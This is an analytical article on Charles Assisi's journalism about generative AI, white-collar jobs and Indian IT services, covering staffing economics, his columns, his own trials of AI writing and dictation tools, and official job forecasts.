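# Charles Assisi on generative AI, jobs and the future of work in India

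## Charles Assisi, the outlets, and the industry at stake

Charles Assisi is an Indian journalist who writes about business, technology and how to manage a working life. He co-founded the media and learning platform Founding Fuel and is a columnist for the newspaper Hindustan Times. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of his writing has been about generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or code in response to a request. India has a lot at stake in this technology because one of its main sources of white-collar work is IT services, the business of building, testing and maintaining software for other companies, often foreign ones.

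### Career and publications

Assisi has a master's degree in economics from Mumbai University and an MBA in finance. According to *Charles Assisi*, his biography on the site of his own company, Founding Fuel, his first big job came in his late twenties, when the German publisher Vogel Burda entered India with the technology magazine CHIP and made him its editor. He was later national technology editor and national business editor at The Times of India, then managing editor of Forbes India, where he also edited its sister title, ForbesLife India. He co-wrote *The Aadhaar Effect*, a book on India's national digital identity system. The biography is flattering, as company biographies tend to be, but the trade outlet afaqs! also reports, in *Founding Fuel, a digital media and learning platform, launched*, that he was part of the leadership team that set up Forbes India.

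That article covers the start of Founding Fuel, which Assisi launched with Indrajit Gupta, a colleague from Forbes India, and C S Swaminathan, who had run an online tutoring business. The company signed an agreement to fill two pages of Mint, HT Media's business daily, every week with exclusive content on entrepreneurship. The deal explains why a reader might connect Assisi with Mint, but it is poor evidence about any particular column because it covered the company's output, and the company drew on a network of outside contributors.

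One piece by Assisi, *Life Hacks 101* (Assisi, 2014), does carry a Mint credit. It describes self-improvement experiments that Mint's editor, R Sukumar, had agreed to let him document. He took personality tests, paying 1,500 rupees for one of them, which marked him as an introvert when he had always thought himself the opposite. He also logged his activities with one web tool and his moods with another. The piece isn't about AI and appeared more than eight years before ChatGPT, but Assisi would later use the same method on AI tools, trying them on himself and reporting what happened, including the unflattering parts.

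By 2019 he was writing for Hindustan Times, which HT Media also publishes. *The new cocaine peddlers* (Assisi, 2019), which is filed under that paper's name on his personal site, begins with a personal finance app he had bought for 299 rupees and left unused. His current biographies all give Hindustan Times as his newspaper. Online Manipal's *Charles Assisi* also lists Shaastra, a magazine from the engineering institute IIT Madras, and journals of the computing society ACM. Founding Fuel credits him with 106 articles on its site, including essays on what people should do when their knowledge goes out of date.

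The record of Assisi's newspaper work is fuller for the first half of 2024. *Articles by Charles Assisi*, a copy of his Hindustan Times author page, shows that he was writing both a personal column called Life Hacks and shorter pieces on business and technology, with subjects from plant-based meat to chip factories. Three of the pieces mention AI in the headline or are plainly about it. The table lists them with his other AI writing and the one Mint piece.

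| Piece | Where it ran | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Life Hacks 101* (not about AI) | Mint | June 2014 |
| *Fake news, AI, and the worries ahead* | Hindustan Times | January 2024 |
| *Best book recommendations; and why humans score over ChatGPT* | Hindustan Times | February 2024 |
| *It may be the buzz word but does AI funding need a sober approach?* | Hindustan Times | April 2024 |
| *AI images and the 'Diversity Error'* | Personal site; first outlet unconfirmed | August 2024 |
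| *When Thinking Starts Making Noise* (on speech-to-text tools) | Founding Fuel | Undated |

There is no confirmed Mint column by Assisi on generative AI from 2022 to 2026. He may still have written one, since old newspaper columns often drop out of search results. Other writers did cover the subject for Mint. D'Monte (2023), in *The Big Jobs Debate*, opened with the founder of the stockbroker Zerodha, who had connected ChatGPT to the firm's systems in half an hour and concluded that software could take over more than a fifth of its jobs. McGrath and Muneer (2025), in *The good news is that AI is hiring*, questioned the corporate promise that AI would remove only menial work.

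*How the middle-class should adjust to AI economy*, published in Hindustan Times on 30 May 2026, could be mistaken for Assisi's work because it appeared in his newspaper and its theme is close to his. The known copies have no byline, and without one the piece should not be attributed to him.

### How Indian IT services firms earn money

The unsigned piece describes the industry well. In the opening lines that Telecomlive reprinted, millions of engineers maintain systems, process tickets and test code for the world's businesses: "If China was the world's factory, India became its back office." Clients paid for known processes to be carried out reliably. QOSHE's *Code Red* (2026), a newspaper editorial from the same day, lists the work multinational firms sent to India over nearly thirty years: software development, back-office processing, accounting support, customer service and research.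 It credits that trade with transforming Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Pune and Gurgaon. Outsourced customer service, the call-centre and support part of the trade, is a separate business from IT services, and official reports often count it as the customer experience (CX) sector.

An IT services firm has traditionally sold staff time. If a foreign bank needs a payments system tested, for example, the firm estimates the hours, assigns a team in India and bills the bank an hourly rate in dollars. It pays the team in rupees, at Indian wages, and keeps the difference. Revenue grows roughly in step with headcount, because billing more hours requires more people.

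The team is what people in the trade call a staffing pyramid, with many junior employees under a few senior ones. Juniors do the routine coding, testing and support. A smaller layer of experienced engineers checks their work, and one or two managers deal with the client. Having so many juniors keeps the average cost of an hour low. Every year some juniors win promotion and others leave for better pay, so the firms replace them with new graduates. The pyramid is therefore also a training system, in which this year's testers become the next decade's project managers.

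### What the software does to a task

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue and answer text. INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of the business school INSEAD, explains the principle with a school puzzle in which a pupil sees a row of shapes and has to guess which comes next. The model finds regularities in its data and uses them to predict the next word from the words before it. Computer code is also text, so the model can write programs and software tests in the same way.

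Suppose a tester at an Indian firm has to check the login page of that foreign bank. The tester reads the specification and writes out cases to try, such as a correct password, a wrong one, and five wrong ones in a row. A language model can draft the list in seconds. The tester might then remove duplicates, add a case the model missed, such as an account that expired overnight, and sign off on the result. This is augmentation, in which the worker keeps the task and does it faster or better with a machine. If the firm instead lets the software write the cases, run them and file the bug reports without a tester, that is automation, in which a machine does a task that a worker used to do. Spotting the missing case takes some AI literacy, which is the general ability to use and judge such systems, not training in one product.

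The second arrangement usually calls for an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. By late 2026, agents regularly complete software jobs that would take an experienced engineer a full day or longer. Dhawan and Doshi (2026) had already concluded in *Factories to the fore*, an opinion piece published in Mint that March, that agents could do much of the work India's IT sector sells, and they urged the country to turn to manufacturing before the boom ended.

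Tasks are a better unit than jobs for thinking about AI's effect on work. *AI Adoption* (2024), from the Indian policy think tank Takshashila Institution, bases its framework for companies on tasks and applies it to IT. A software tester's job, for example, includes several tasks besides writing test cases, and a model may do one of them very well and another badly. *Emerging economies need to use AI differently*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times (October 2026), argues that these economies should maximise augmentation and avoid automation.

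That goal protects jobs less than it seems to. If a tool lets each of ten testers do 43 per cent more work, all ten keep the task and gain from augmentation, but seven of them can now do what ten did before. Unless more testing work comes in, the firm needs three fewer testers.

### From faster work to fewer hours

Under an hourly contract, a firm that works more efficiently can earn less. In a hypothetical project of 10,000 hours billed at 25 dollars an hour, with wages and overheads of 15 dollars an hour, the client pays 250,000 dollars and the firm keeps 100,000. If a coding and testing tool saves 30 per cent of the hours, the firm bills 7,000 hours, the client pays 175,000 dollars, and the firm keeps 70,000.

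A fixed price lets the firm keep the saving, at least for a while. If the client has agreed to pay 250,000 dollars for the finished system, that payment stays the same when the firm's costs drop from 150,000 dollars to 105,000. At renewal the client, who will also have read about AI, will ask for a lower price, and a rival may offer one. A report by the consultancy EY, with a foreword co-signed by an executive of the industry body Nasscom, describes a shift towards contracts that tie payment to outcomes. Such contracts can protect a firm's profit margin, but the 3,000 hours of work that supported jobs are lost under either kind of contract.

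Junior hiring falls faster than junior employment. A firm with 60 juniors at the base of its staffing pyramid might, in a normal year, promote 12 and lose another 12, so it recruits 24 graduates to replace them. If tools reduce the junior posts it needs by a fifth, to 48, it recruits only 12, because 36 juniors remain after the usual promotions and departures. That year's intake halves without any dismissals. With no further change, recruitment would recover to about 19 the next year. But if better tools cut the posts needed by another fifth, the intake would fall to about nine.

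These numbers are made up, but the pattern fits what reporters describe. In October 2026, CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) reported that India's biggest IT firms were hiring far fewer fresh graduates as AI changed the skills they looked for. Industry experts warned CNA of a later shortage of experienced workers, as one would expect from the pyramid, because a firm that skips several intakes of juniors will eventually have nobody to promote. A month earlier, *एक्सप्लेनर* (2026), an explainer in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala, had traced the new debate over IT jobs and hiring to the same cause, being able to do more work with fewer employees.

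### Why cheaper work could mean more of it

The arithmetic so far holds the amount of work fixed, but lower prices may increase it. A bank that shelved the replacement of an old system at 250,000 dollars may order it at 175,000. If a tool saves a share *s* of the hours on each project, the volume of projects must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep total hours steady. A saving of 30 per cent requires 43 per cent more projects, and a saving of half requires twice as many. With hourly rates constant and the full saving passed on to clients, total hours rise only if the price elasticity of demand is above one, meaning that orders grow more than in proportion as the price falls.

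Nobody can know that elasticity in advance, but there are reasons to think that AI creates some work of its own. An article in Mint pointed out that somebody has to connect a chatbot to a company's databases, teach it the business rules, secure it and check its answers, and Indian firms have done that sort of work for years. The brokerage Systematix takes a similar view in a November report, webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026). It says clients need help with integration and data, which could sustain demand for the firms even as automation squeezes their labour-based model. Frank D'Souza, a co-founder of the IT services company Cognizant, told Northeastern University's D'Amore-McKim School of Business that a more technology-intensive world will need people to install and maintain the technology, in kinds of jobs that do not exist yet. He also accepts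 that millions of Indian service workers face disruption, and that today's workers may have to reinvent themselves two or three times.

The industry likes to cite a precedent from the late 1990s, when Western companies paid Indian firms handsomely to fix the "Y2K bug", which people feared would make old computers misread the year 2000. Al Majalla's *Will chatbots eat India's IT industry?* reports the hope that AI will bring a series of small Y2Ks, as clients hurry to keep up with each new wave of tools. One weakness in the comparison is that Y2K repairs were laborious and every client's system was different, while a tool that clients can install themselves brings in no installation fees. Agents that write software can presumably do much of the integration work as well.

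Even if the optimists are right about demand, the graduates may not benefit from it. Linking a model to a bank's records and vouching for its answers requires people who already know how banks' systems fail, and those people are in the middle of the staffing pyramid. Systematix's forecast for the firms and CNA's report on the graduates can therefore both be correct. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, also leaves the question open in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025). It gives one scenario with net job losses by 2031 and another with large gains, each based on stated assumptions that may not hold.

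## What Assisi has argued about work and skills

Assisi was writing about AI and livelihoods in Mint almost six years before ChatGPT. His January 2017 column *Be afraid. But not very afraid* (Assisi, 2017), published under the Mint on Sunday label, is the fullest case he is known to have made about technology and white-collar jobs. The AI he had in mind matches taxis with passengers or picks shares. People often asked him why he had left his comfort zone as a journalist, and he answered in the column that otherwise he would be "obsolete before I hail the next Uber".

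### From Uber to the stock analyst

The argument moves from taxis to other people's livelihoods in five steps:

1. Uber owns no taxis and loses money, yet it is among the world's most valuable start-ups. Its strength is AI, which balances drivers, passengers and fares in real time, something human managers could not do.
2. Similar software can do professional work. Joyson Thomas, whom Assisi knew from the media company Network18, had started Markets Mojo, a service in which a few hundred algorithms ask an investor about risk, money and time and then build a portfolio.
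3. Those algorithms contain what Assisi spent years studying, and they keep improving. His finance degree is therefore no longer worth the paper.
4. Research analysts and investment advisers may lose their customers. Stockbrokers will too, if regulators ever let the algorithms trade on their own.
5. The software is here to stay, so people should find out how it works, use it and keep learning.

Assisi's argument relies mostly on the example of Markets Mojo. He looked it over and thought it did a decent job and saved him time, but he declined to endorse it because he couldn't judge how good the algorithms were. That admission is honest, but it leaves his argument incomplete, since a service that picks bad shares is no threat to a competent analyst. Advisers also do more than pick shares, such as talking nervous clients out of selling everything in a crash. Assisi gives no figures on what was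 happening to analysts' jobs.

Assisi's material on Uber is weaker. Drivers told him that a passenger's rating affects the fare at busy times, but he wasn't sure this was true, and Uber had not replied to his questions after two weeks. He also reports, without a source, that no Uber office anywhere is allowed more than three people. That can't be right, because the company already employed thousands.

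Assisi concludes that readers should be afraid, because their days are numbered if they stop learning, but not *very* afraid, because Girish Nathan, a machine-learning scientist at Microsoft, had told him that safeguards keep personal information anonymous. This reassurance is the oddest step in the argument, because it concerns privacy and the column began with a fear about livelihoods. It is weak even on privacy, because Nathan had also told him that the big platforms could work out which apartment block he lived in.

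Assisi's only reassurance about jobs is his advice to keep learning, which he supports with examples from his own habits. His spreadsheets showed that he worked best early, so he was usually up by 4am. He set up automatic alerts for price drops on books he wanted. After he changed how he lived, an app showed his heart rate falling from the 80s to the mid-70s. These habits may well have made him healthier and better organised, but they don't show that a research analyst who adopted them would keep her job.

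About a month later, Assisi opposed slowing automation. Bill Gates had proposed a tax on robots partly for that purpose, and Assisi disagreed in the Founding Fuel newsletter *Surviving the future*. He wondered whether people had asked the same questions during the industrial revolution, and he thought humans had to accept the inevitable, though he admitted he had no answers about what lay ahead. The comparison doesn't answer Gates's point about speed, because a new machine can make a country richer over a century and still ruin weavers who are mid-career when it arrives. Assisi expected AI to give people more free hours than they had ever thought possible, but he did not say who would pay them for that time.

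### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

In his 2018 Founding Fuel essay *The half-life of truth is 45 years*, Assisi drew on the scientist Samuel Arbesman's use of half-life, the time in which half of something decays, to discuss how fast knowledge goes out of date. His example is a doctor who graduated in 1950 and whose entire knowledge of liver disease had supposedly been settled or become obsolete 45 years later. He asked whether people with outdated knowledge have a moral duty to go on practising, and whether everyone else has a duty to reject them. He noted that outsiders tend to mistake such people's obsolescence for experience.

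The figure is much less alarming than his example. The blog Farnam Street explains that it comes from a study in which experts judged whether old papers on cirrhosis and hepatitis were still factual, out of date or disproved. After 45 years, half of the knowledge was out of date or disproved. If the decay is steady, the share that still holds after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/45). About 86 per cent of a doctor's knowledge would then still hold after ten years, and about 54 per cent after a 40-year career. On these numbers, a liver specialist needs regular refresher courses rather than a new profession. Programming skills surely age faster, but Assisi has no figure for them.

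His other measure is how long knowledge takes to double. He wrote that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s, seven by 1980 and three and a half in 2010, and was projected to take two months in 2020. Doubling every two months would mean growing 64-fold in a year. Nobody's understanding of medicine grows that fast, so the projection presumably counts publications and data, most of which no single doctor needs.

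Assisi concludes that no entrepreneur can follow every idea, learn all the time and keep up a huge network. He bases this on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that a person can maintain about 150 relationships. Dunbar was counting acquaintances rather than ideas, so this is an analogy at best, but the conclusion is sensible and softens the 2017 column a good deal. The hard part is then choosing what to learn, and Assisi offers little guidance on that beyond the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's list of hollow achievements, such as degrees without erudition.

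He also mentions that he had a weekly column on Mint's website, so the known Mint pieces are probably a small part of what he wrote for the paper.

### Indian IT in 2018

Assisi wrote *Paul Allen the artist versus Bill Gates the entrepreneur* in October 2018, after the death of Allen, Microsoft's co-founder. Most of the essay contrasts people who love code with people who do whatever keeps a company alive, but it also discusses the future of Indian IT services. His Indian example of the second group is F C Kohli, the first chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), now the country's largest IT company. In the 1970s, Kohli reasoned that Western companies would not buy software products from a poor country and that Indian companies could not afford them. He sold engineers' labour instead, and used the exchange rate to undercut American firms.

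Purists told Assisi that Kohli had created a class of "coding coolies" and should have steered India towards products. Assisi thinks they missed the big picture, because he can't name any Indian product company that came out of the same conditions.

By 2018, though, he thought those who urged Indian IT firms to build their own products had a point. Anand Deshpande, the founder of Persistent Systems, had long insisted that the firms needed to do so to survive. Persistent had just missed its revenue target of $500 million, bringing in $420 million, but a third of that revenue came from social media, mobile, analytics and cloud computing, where its bigger rivals were only starting to earn. To catch up, Assisi wrote, firms had to retrain their older staff and hire new people on lower salaries to protect their margins.

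Assisi's evidence for this is one company's revenue, a second-hand account of a staff meeting, and his memories of having tea with Kohli. He also includes a counterexample, his closest friend, who built military-grade encryption software in India, found no buyers in the West and died heartbroken.

Reskilling may be harder than Assisi suggests. In Open's *Layoffs in India's IT Sector*, the recruiter Kris Lakshmikanth estimated that most of the people laid off in one round of cuts could not be retrained. This is his impression, and recruiters benefit when firms hire from outside. But Assisi treats reskilling as something a firm simply decides to do, and doesn't consider the possibility that many workers can't be retrained.

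The advice to hire cheaper newcomers has held up less well, because it depends on junior jobs, where AI cuts hiring first. Kohli's exchange-rate advantage has a similar problem, because there is no wage to undercut when software does the testing.

### After ChatGPT

Ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Assisi moderated an online conversation with Bob Johansen, a futurist at the Institute for the Future in California, for a seminar at the business school IIM Bangalore. In *FF Life*, Assisi (2023) put the part of the conversation about AI under the heading "Don't fight AI. Augment yourself."

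All the reasoning under that heading is Johansen's. He is an author who found first drafts the hardest part of writing and planned to leave them to AI tools. He had already used GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for his latest book. He expected such tools to enrich his writing without replacing him, and saw them as a hedge against ageing. Assisi called Johansen's answer compelling and told readers to pay attention to it right away.

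Johansen's evidence is his own experience as an established author, who can hand over the first draft because publishers want his name and judgement. But in a law firm or consultancy, writing first drafts is often a junior's whole job. Johansen also predicted in the same conversation that today's video-meeting software would look crude in ten years. If writing tools improve as much, it is hard to see why they would be limited to first drafts. Assisi doesn't report asking him about this.

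Assisi's Hindustan Times columns on AI in early 2024 covered other subjects. In January he wrote about fake news, featuring Jency Jacob of the fact-checking site BoomLive. In April he asked whether AI funding needed a more sober approach. He also described AI's key turning point as machine learning, in which algorithms learn from data without explicit programming.

Assisi returned to the subject of jobs that December in *AI and the future of work*, a Hindustan Times column (Assisi, 2024). He began with Uber again, this time from the driver's point of view. K L Mukesh, an investor in Bengaluru, told him that a driver's boss is already software and that everybody else is headed the same way. Kavi Arasu, a consultant and colleague of Assisi's, asked what happens when the subtle skills people bring to their work are no longer hard to copy. Assisi added that the question applies to managers, consultants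 and teachers, who had thought their jobs were safer.

These are the opinions of two people Assisi knows, and they describe different problems. Mukesh's driver still has a job but may need a right to appeal unfair decisions made by the software. Arasu worries about whether the job will survive, which undermines the advice Assisi gave in 2017, because a worker who learns a new skill may not stay ahead for long if software can easily copy it.

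### One professional and a graduating class

"Keep learning" was good advice for Assisi himself. By 2017 he had run newsrooms and helped start a company, and he could call a scientist at Microsoft when he didn't understand something. A 22-year-old new engineering graduate has none of those advantages and faces a lot of competition. In *How India can protect jobs amidst the rapid AI march*, Rao (2025) says India produces more than 10 million graduates a year, including 1.5 million engineers, and that many of them remain underemployed or poorly paid.

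Suppose that 100 graduates apply for 60 junior posts, and that AI skills let a worker do 43 per cent more, the same gain as for the software testers in the earlier example. If only one graduate follows the advice and masters the tools, she almost certainly gets a post, and somebody else misses out. If all 100 master them, nobody stands out, and 42 people can do the work of 60. Each graduate's chance of a job then falls from 60 per cent to 42 per cent. To employ the whole class, the amount of work would have to grow by 138 per cent.

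Each reader of the column is still right to learn, because anyone who refuses falls behind those who learn. So the advice can be sound for every reader and still disappoint them as a group.

Assisi doesn't discuss how many jobs there will be, though he was writing a personal column, not a plan for the labour market. His own example shows why the number matters. Thomas secured his future by building software intended to eliminate research analysts and advisers. If it succeeds, most of those analysts can't secure their own futures by building similar software.

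In a Gresham College lecture, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) distinguished frictional technological unemployment, in which work exists but people can't take it up, from the structural kind, in which there isn't enough work. Education only partly helps with frictional unemployment, because a lack of skills is just one obstacle. A graduate with the right skills may still be unable to afford a room in Bengaluru, for instance. Susskind considers more education ineffective against structural unemployment.

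A whole class can gain if its skills bring in work from elsewhere, and the best example in Assisi's writing is Kohli. TCS's customers were abroad, so Indian engineers could prosper as a group without taking one another's jobs. Better AI skills might win India more foreign work in the same way. Besides training, the engineers of the 1970s needed Kohli to find the buyers.

In *AI won’t create India’s jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026), Ashoka University's policy centre, ICPP, recommends both targeted AI training and the creation of productive work outside farming, since many of India's new jobs are in low-productivity agriculture or informal services. The technology sector alone is unlikely to create enough of this work. Even in NITI Aayog's hopeful scenario, it would add up to 4 million jobs by 2031, fewer than the number of engineers who graduate in three years.

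## Assisi's own trials of AI tools

Assisi has followed his own advice to learn about new software by using it. Since 2023 he has published three trials of AI tools on tasks from his trade: writing a newsletter, recommending books and drafting an essay. He had AI do almost all the writing in the first trial. In the last, he meant to dictate the whole essay but typed most of it.

### A newsletter written by GPT-4

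On 17 November 2023, Founding Fuel published *GPT-4 and ChatAI could be your digital genie* under Assisi's byline. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, had generated nearly all of it, including the pictures. Assisi explains in a short introduction that the humans thought up questions a newcomer might ask, which "took some doing". They set the output to "precise", asked for accessible and slightly humorous language, and insisted on citations to stop the software making things up. Then they checked the parts that came with citations, made minor edits and sent the newsletter out.

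The result is a readable beginner's guide that also covers false answers and regulation. It compares a search engine to a librarian who hands over a stack of books, and a chatbot to a personal librarian who also reads them and reports the relevant part. For a leaking tap, the search engine returns a list of articles and videos, while the chatbot gives step-by-step instructions and can take follow-up questions, such as what to do without a wrench.

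Assisi published that comparison, but GPT-4 generated it, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks. It also doesn't mention that someone who reads only the summary has to trust it without seeing who wrote the books. Later in the newsletter, GPT-4's output includes advice to verify important answers against reliable sources, which would mean going back to the books.

A few errors got through. GPT-4 expanded LLM as "Language Model", omitting "large". It described itself as a parrot that understands what it repeats, then attributed ChatGPT's false answers to a lack of understanding. The humans' questions also called what is evidently ChatGPT "ChatAI", and GPT-4 repeated the name, calling ChatAI its own "chatty sibling".

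These mistakes are small, but they show a gap in the checking. The team checked the passages with citations, but definitions and analogies rarely have any. An editor had to know the subject already to catch these errors, and the newsletter's intended readers, who were new to the subject, were unlikely to catch them.

Assisi concluded that AI tools could be "a powerful ally" and that ignoring them was "living in denial". The trial shows that in 2023 a model could write a publishable explainer on a well-documented subject, with people supervising. The summary at the top of the page credits these tools with "dramatically amplifying human productivity". The newsletter doesn't support that claim, because Assisi doesn't report how long the questions, checks and edits took, or how long he would have needed to write it himself. The newsletter also has no interviews or new facts, which are the expensive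 part of journalism.

Three years on, the contrast between chatbots and search engines has mostly disappeared, because chatbots now search the web themselves. In *Who would've thought something could replace Google*, a Mint column, Joseph (2025) reported that he hadn't googled anything for weeks. He found ChatGPT very useful for search but dismissed its conversational ability, one of the main attractions in GPT-4's version, as a gimmick.

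The models have also improved a lot. Anand's Talks (2026), a site with notes from an April workshop, reports that the speaker, Anand S, rated the best AI of March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, at the level of a high-school student. By the time of the workshop, some models were reliably outperforming a tenured professor on average benchmark scores, and the price of the same job had fallen 1,500-fold, to two cents. School grades are a loose measure of software, but the improvement is clear, and GPT-4's mistakes are weak evidence about current tools. The editors were responsible for the gap in the checking, so a better model wouldn't close it.

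### Book lists from people and from ChatGPT

In February 2024, Assisi compared ChatGPT's book recommendations with people's in his Hindustan Times column *Best book recommendations; and why humans score over ChatGPT*. According to the column's summary on his author page, three books made every list: Ramachandra Guha's *India After Gandhi*, P Sainath's *Everybody Loves a Good Drought* and Amartya Sen's *The Argumentative Indian*. The surprise was ChatGPT's recommendation of Suketu Mehta's *This Land Is Our Land: An Immigrant's Manifesto*.

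According to the headline, the humans won. The summary gives no reason, and newspaper editors often write the headlines, so it is unclear why Assisi preferred the human lists. The three overlapping books don't favour either side, because they are among the best-known modern books about India. Well-read people would be likely to name them, as would a system that had learned from their writing.

Mehta's book is a more interesting choice. It defends migration, largely to the United States and other rich countries, and Indian readers probably know him better for *Maximum City*, his book about Mumbai. If the lists were meant to be about India, as the shared titles suggest, ChatGPT may have linked the right author to the wrong book. It may instead have made a less obvious but useful suggestion, as a good bookseller might, and the title alone isn't enough to tell which.

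In a fairer contest, readers would not know where each list came from, and they would say which books they wanted to read or, better, which ones they were glad to have read. Assisi presumably knew which list was ChatGPT's, and a reader who knows that may see an unusual choice as inspired when it comes from a friend but as a mistake when it comes from a machine.

Five Books, a website that normally interviews human experts about the best books in their fields, has also asked chatbots for recommendations more than once. In an early interview, the model's output listed popularity and critical acclaim as the criteria for its choice of books on AI. Those criteria would produce the sort of overlap Assisi found. When Roell (2026) asked ChatGPT about its criteria in *The Best AI Books in 2026*, its answer put timeliness and relevance first. Neither answer is solid evidence of how the books were chosen,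 because a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its list, and the explanation can be plausible without being true.

The way a person asks for book recommendations may matter more than the model they use. In TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT my entire bookshelf*, the writer was tired of obvious recommendations and did not request any at first. Instead, the writer listed favourite authors and books, then had ChatGPT ask about others they might have forgotten. The headline calls the result "the world's most personalized librarian", though this is one satisfied user's opinion. Still, a friend who recommends a book usually knows what the other person likes. If Assisi gave ChatGPT only a bare request in 2024, it lacked that knowledge.

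### Dictating an essay

Assisi's third trial, the most detailed, didn't go to plan. In the undated Founding Fuel essay *When Thinking Starts Making Noise*, he describes promising his team that he would dictate the whole piece. Earlier speech software had struggled with Indian accents, and most people he knew had gone back to their keyboards. Then a friend told him about WisprFlow, a dictation tool that worked well enough to change his habits within days. He started pacing the room as he spoke, and sometimes discovered his argument halfway through a sentence.

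The dictated passages were longer, looser and more conversational than his typed ones, and occasionally livelier. But he kept switching between voice and keyboard, and when he finished, he noticed he had typed most of the essay. He decided to dictate when getting raw ideas down and to type any argument in which each sentence has to build on the last.

He thinks this is because typing slows the mind just enough to allow editing, while speech gets ahead of it. That may be true of him, but practice could explain the result equally well, since Assisi has typed for a living for decades and was new to composing aloud. The famous editors he admires could dictate a front-page story without pausing, and he concedes that a person can learn to speak slowly and deliberately.

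He also interviewed Ben Butterworth, who built the dictation app DuckType and has far more practice with dictation. Butterworth turned to speech after repetitive strain injuries and surgery on his arm. He has dictated hundreds of thousands of words, and speaking gradually became easier for him than typing. For a worker with damaged wrists, dictation may make it possible to keep a desk job, a benefit that an average time saving would not show.

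Privacy bothered Assisi more than prose style. While dictating to his laptop, he caught himself whispering even though he was alone in his room. Another time, when someone was moving about elsewhere in the house, he lowered his voice midway through a personal sentence and then stopped. He calls keyboards "privacy technologies" because someone three feet away can't tell whether a person typing is drafting a resignation letter or ordering groceries. He also began editing his thoughts before he spoke them, which defeated the purpose of thinking aloud. Any firm that wants its staff to dictate in an open-plan office will face this problem, which a test of transcription accuracy would not reveal.

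Assisi is less convincing when he argues that dictation software makes speech, which used to vanish, searchable and permanent, hesitations included. Whether it does depends on how its makers and users set it up, and an online document can also store every deleted draft of a typed sentence. The company that runs the software can therefore have access to typed words that people in the room never hear. Butterworth complains more specifically that some dictation products appear able to capture what is on the screen as well as what the user says, and he called parts of the industry "user hostile". He sells a rival product, so his criticism needs independent support, but a lawyer or banker could check a tool for screen capture before using it on client files.

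Assisi also presents his experience as part of a wider shift to voice. One of his examples is WhatsApp, which he says has become a voice-first platform for millions of users. According to his May 2024 Hindustan Times column, though, voice notes made up 5 per cent of WhatsApp messages, or seven billion of the roughly 140 billion sent each day.

Assisi's distinction between voice and keyboard may not last. He says AI features already help him structure an interview or a story. Current language models can also turn rambling dictation into an orderly draft, which would remove much of the practical need to type. Assisi would probably not want that, since he values the keyboard for the thinking he does while typing, and an orderly draft can make an argument look better worked out than it is.

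### What one writer's trials can show

A single trial can prove that a task is possible, as the GPT-4 newsletter did. Trials like Assisi's are also good for finding problems that a researcher might not think to measure, such as the whispering or the errors in passages without citations.

Assisi's trials can't show how much time a tool saves on average. For example, if he normally needs six hours to write a newsletter, and instead spends one hour questioning GPT-4, two hours checking and half an hour editing, he saves two and a half hours. If he also spends three hours checking the passages without citations, he loses half an hour. Whether the tool saves time therefore depends on how carefully a newsroom checks its output.

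To measure an AI tool's effect properly, a researcher could recruit 200 writers, choose 100 of them at random to use the tool, and give everyone the same assignment. Editors would grade the articles without knowing which writers had used it. Random selection should make the two groups alike in skill and enthusiasm, so a clear difference in time or quality would be due to the tool. Assisi can't be in both groups, and he is far from a typical writer. He chose the tools himself, enjoys gadgets, and has decades of practice at spotting bad sentences.

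A large sample is useful only if the test measures the right thing. HKU Bulletin (2026), a magazine of the University of Hong Kong, describes a creativity test in which people and AI systems had to list ten words as different from one another as possible. "Cat, algebra, monsoon" would be a better start than "cat, dog, horse". The researchers collected answers from 10,000 people in Asia, North America, Europe and Australia, and 200,000 answers from various AI platforms. Both groups averaged about 79 out of 100.

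One of the researchers, Professor Shen, explained the tie by saying that language models learn from human data and so should score the same as humans on average. That can't be a general rule, because models trained on human text now beat experts at many tasks. The average also combines different platforms, so it may hide large differences between them.

A bigger limitation for understanding office work is that the study compared people and models working separately. Assisi's trials involve a person using a tool, which is how most offices use AI. The study also asked for ten unrelated words, while a newsletter has to be accurate and make sense from one paragraph to the next. So the Hong Kong test, though much more precise than Assisi's trials, is much less like his job.

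An OpenAI study that Anand S cited at the April workshop comes closer to real occupations. According to the summary in Anand's Talks, AI already outperforms humans on many core tasks of accountants, auditors and software developers, while humans still lead in civil engineering and financial management. OpenAI sells the technology, but the uneven results are a reason not to generalise from journalism, or from any one trade, to all white-collar work.

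Journalists are still running trials of this kind. *Compare and contrast* (Baldwin, 2026) compares the Charleston City Paper, a South Carolina newspaper, with an AI generator to assess how accurate and efficient AI is and how likely it is to replace the staff. A side-by-side test can help assess accuracy and efficiency, but replacement also depends on what the owner can afford and whether readers would pay for AI-written articles, which such a test can't measure.

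Assisi's trials also don't show what happens to the people whose work the software takes over. His dictation essay begins with a fond memory of the harried boss and the assistant scribbling in shorthand, and he remarks that the new software does far more than such an assistant could. He tells the story from the boss's point of view, but software that good would mean the assistant had to look for another job.

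## Indian forecasts, company statements and employment data

An assistant's chances of finding another job after losing her work to software depend on who is hiring and for what. Government advisers, investors, executives and economists in India have produced many figures on this, some much more reliable than others.

### Two official scenarios for 2031

NITI Aayog's scenarios cover technology workers and customer-service workers separately. In the low scenario, India carries on as usual. In the high one, government, industry and universities act together, mainly through a proposed national mission for AI education and retraining.

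| Workforce | 2023 | 2031, low scenario | 2031, high scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million (down 20–25%) | 10 million (up 25–33%) |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million (down 10–28%) | 3.1 million (up 24–55%) |

The technology figures include technical staff at banks, retailers and other companies outside the industry, so they are higher than Nasscom's count of about six million.

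One of the report's forewords compares a loss of 1.5 million jobs with a gain of up to 4 million. This makes the plan look better than it should, because the 1.5 million is the smallest loss consistent with the technology figures and excludes customer service. Together, the technology and customer service workforces would lose between 1.7 and 2.7 million jobs in the low scenario and gain between 2.6 and 3.6 million in the high one.

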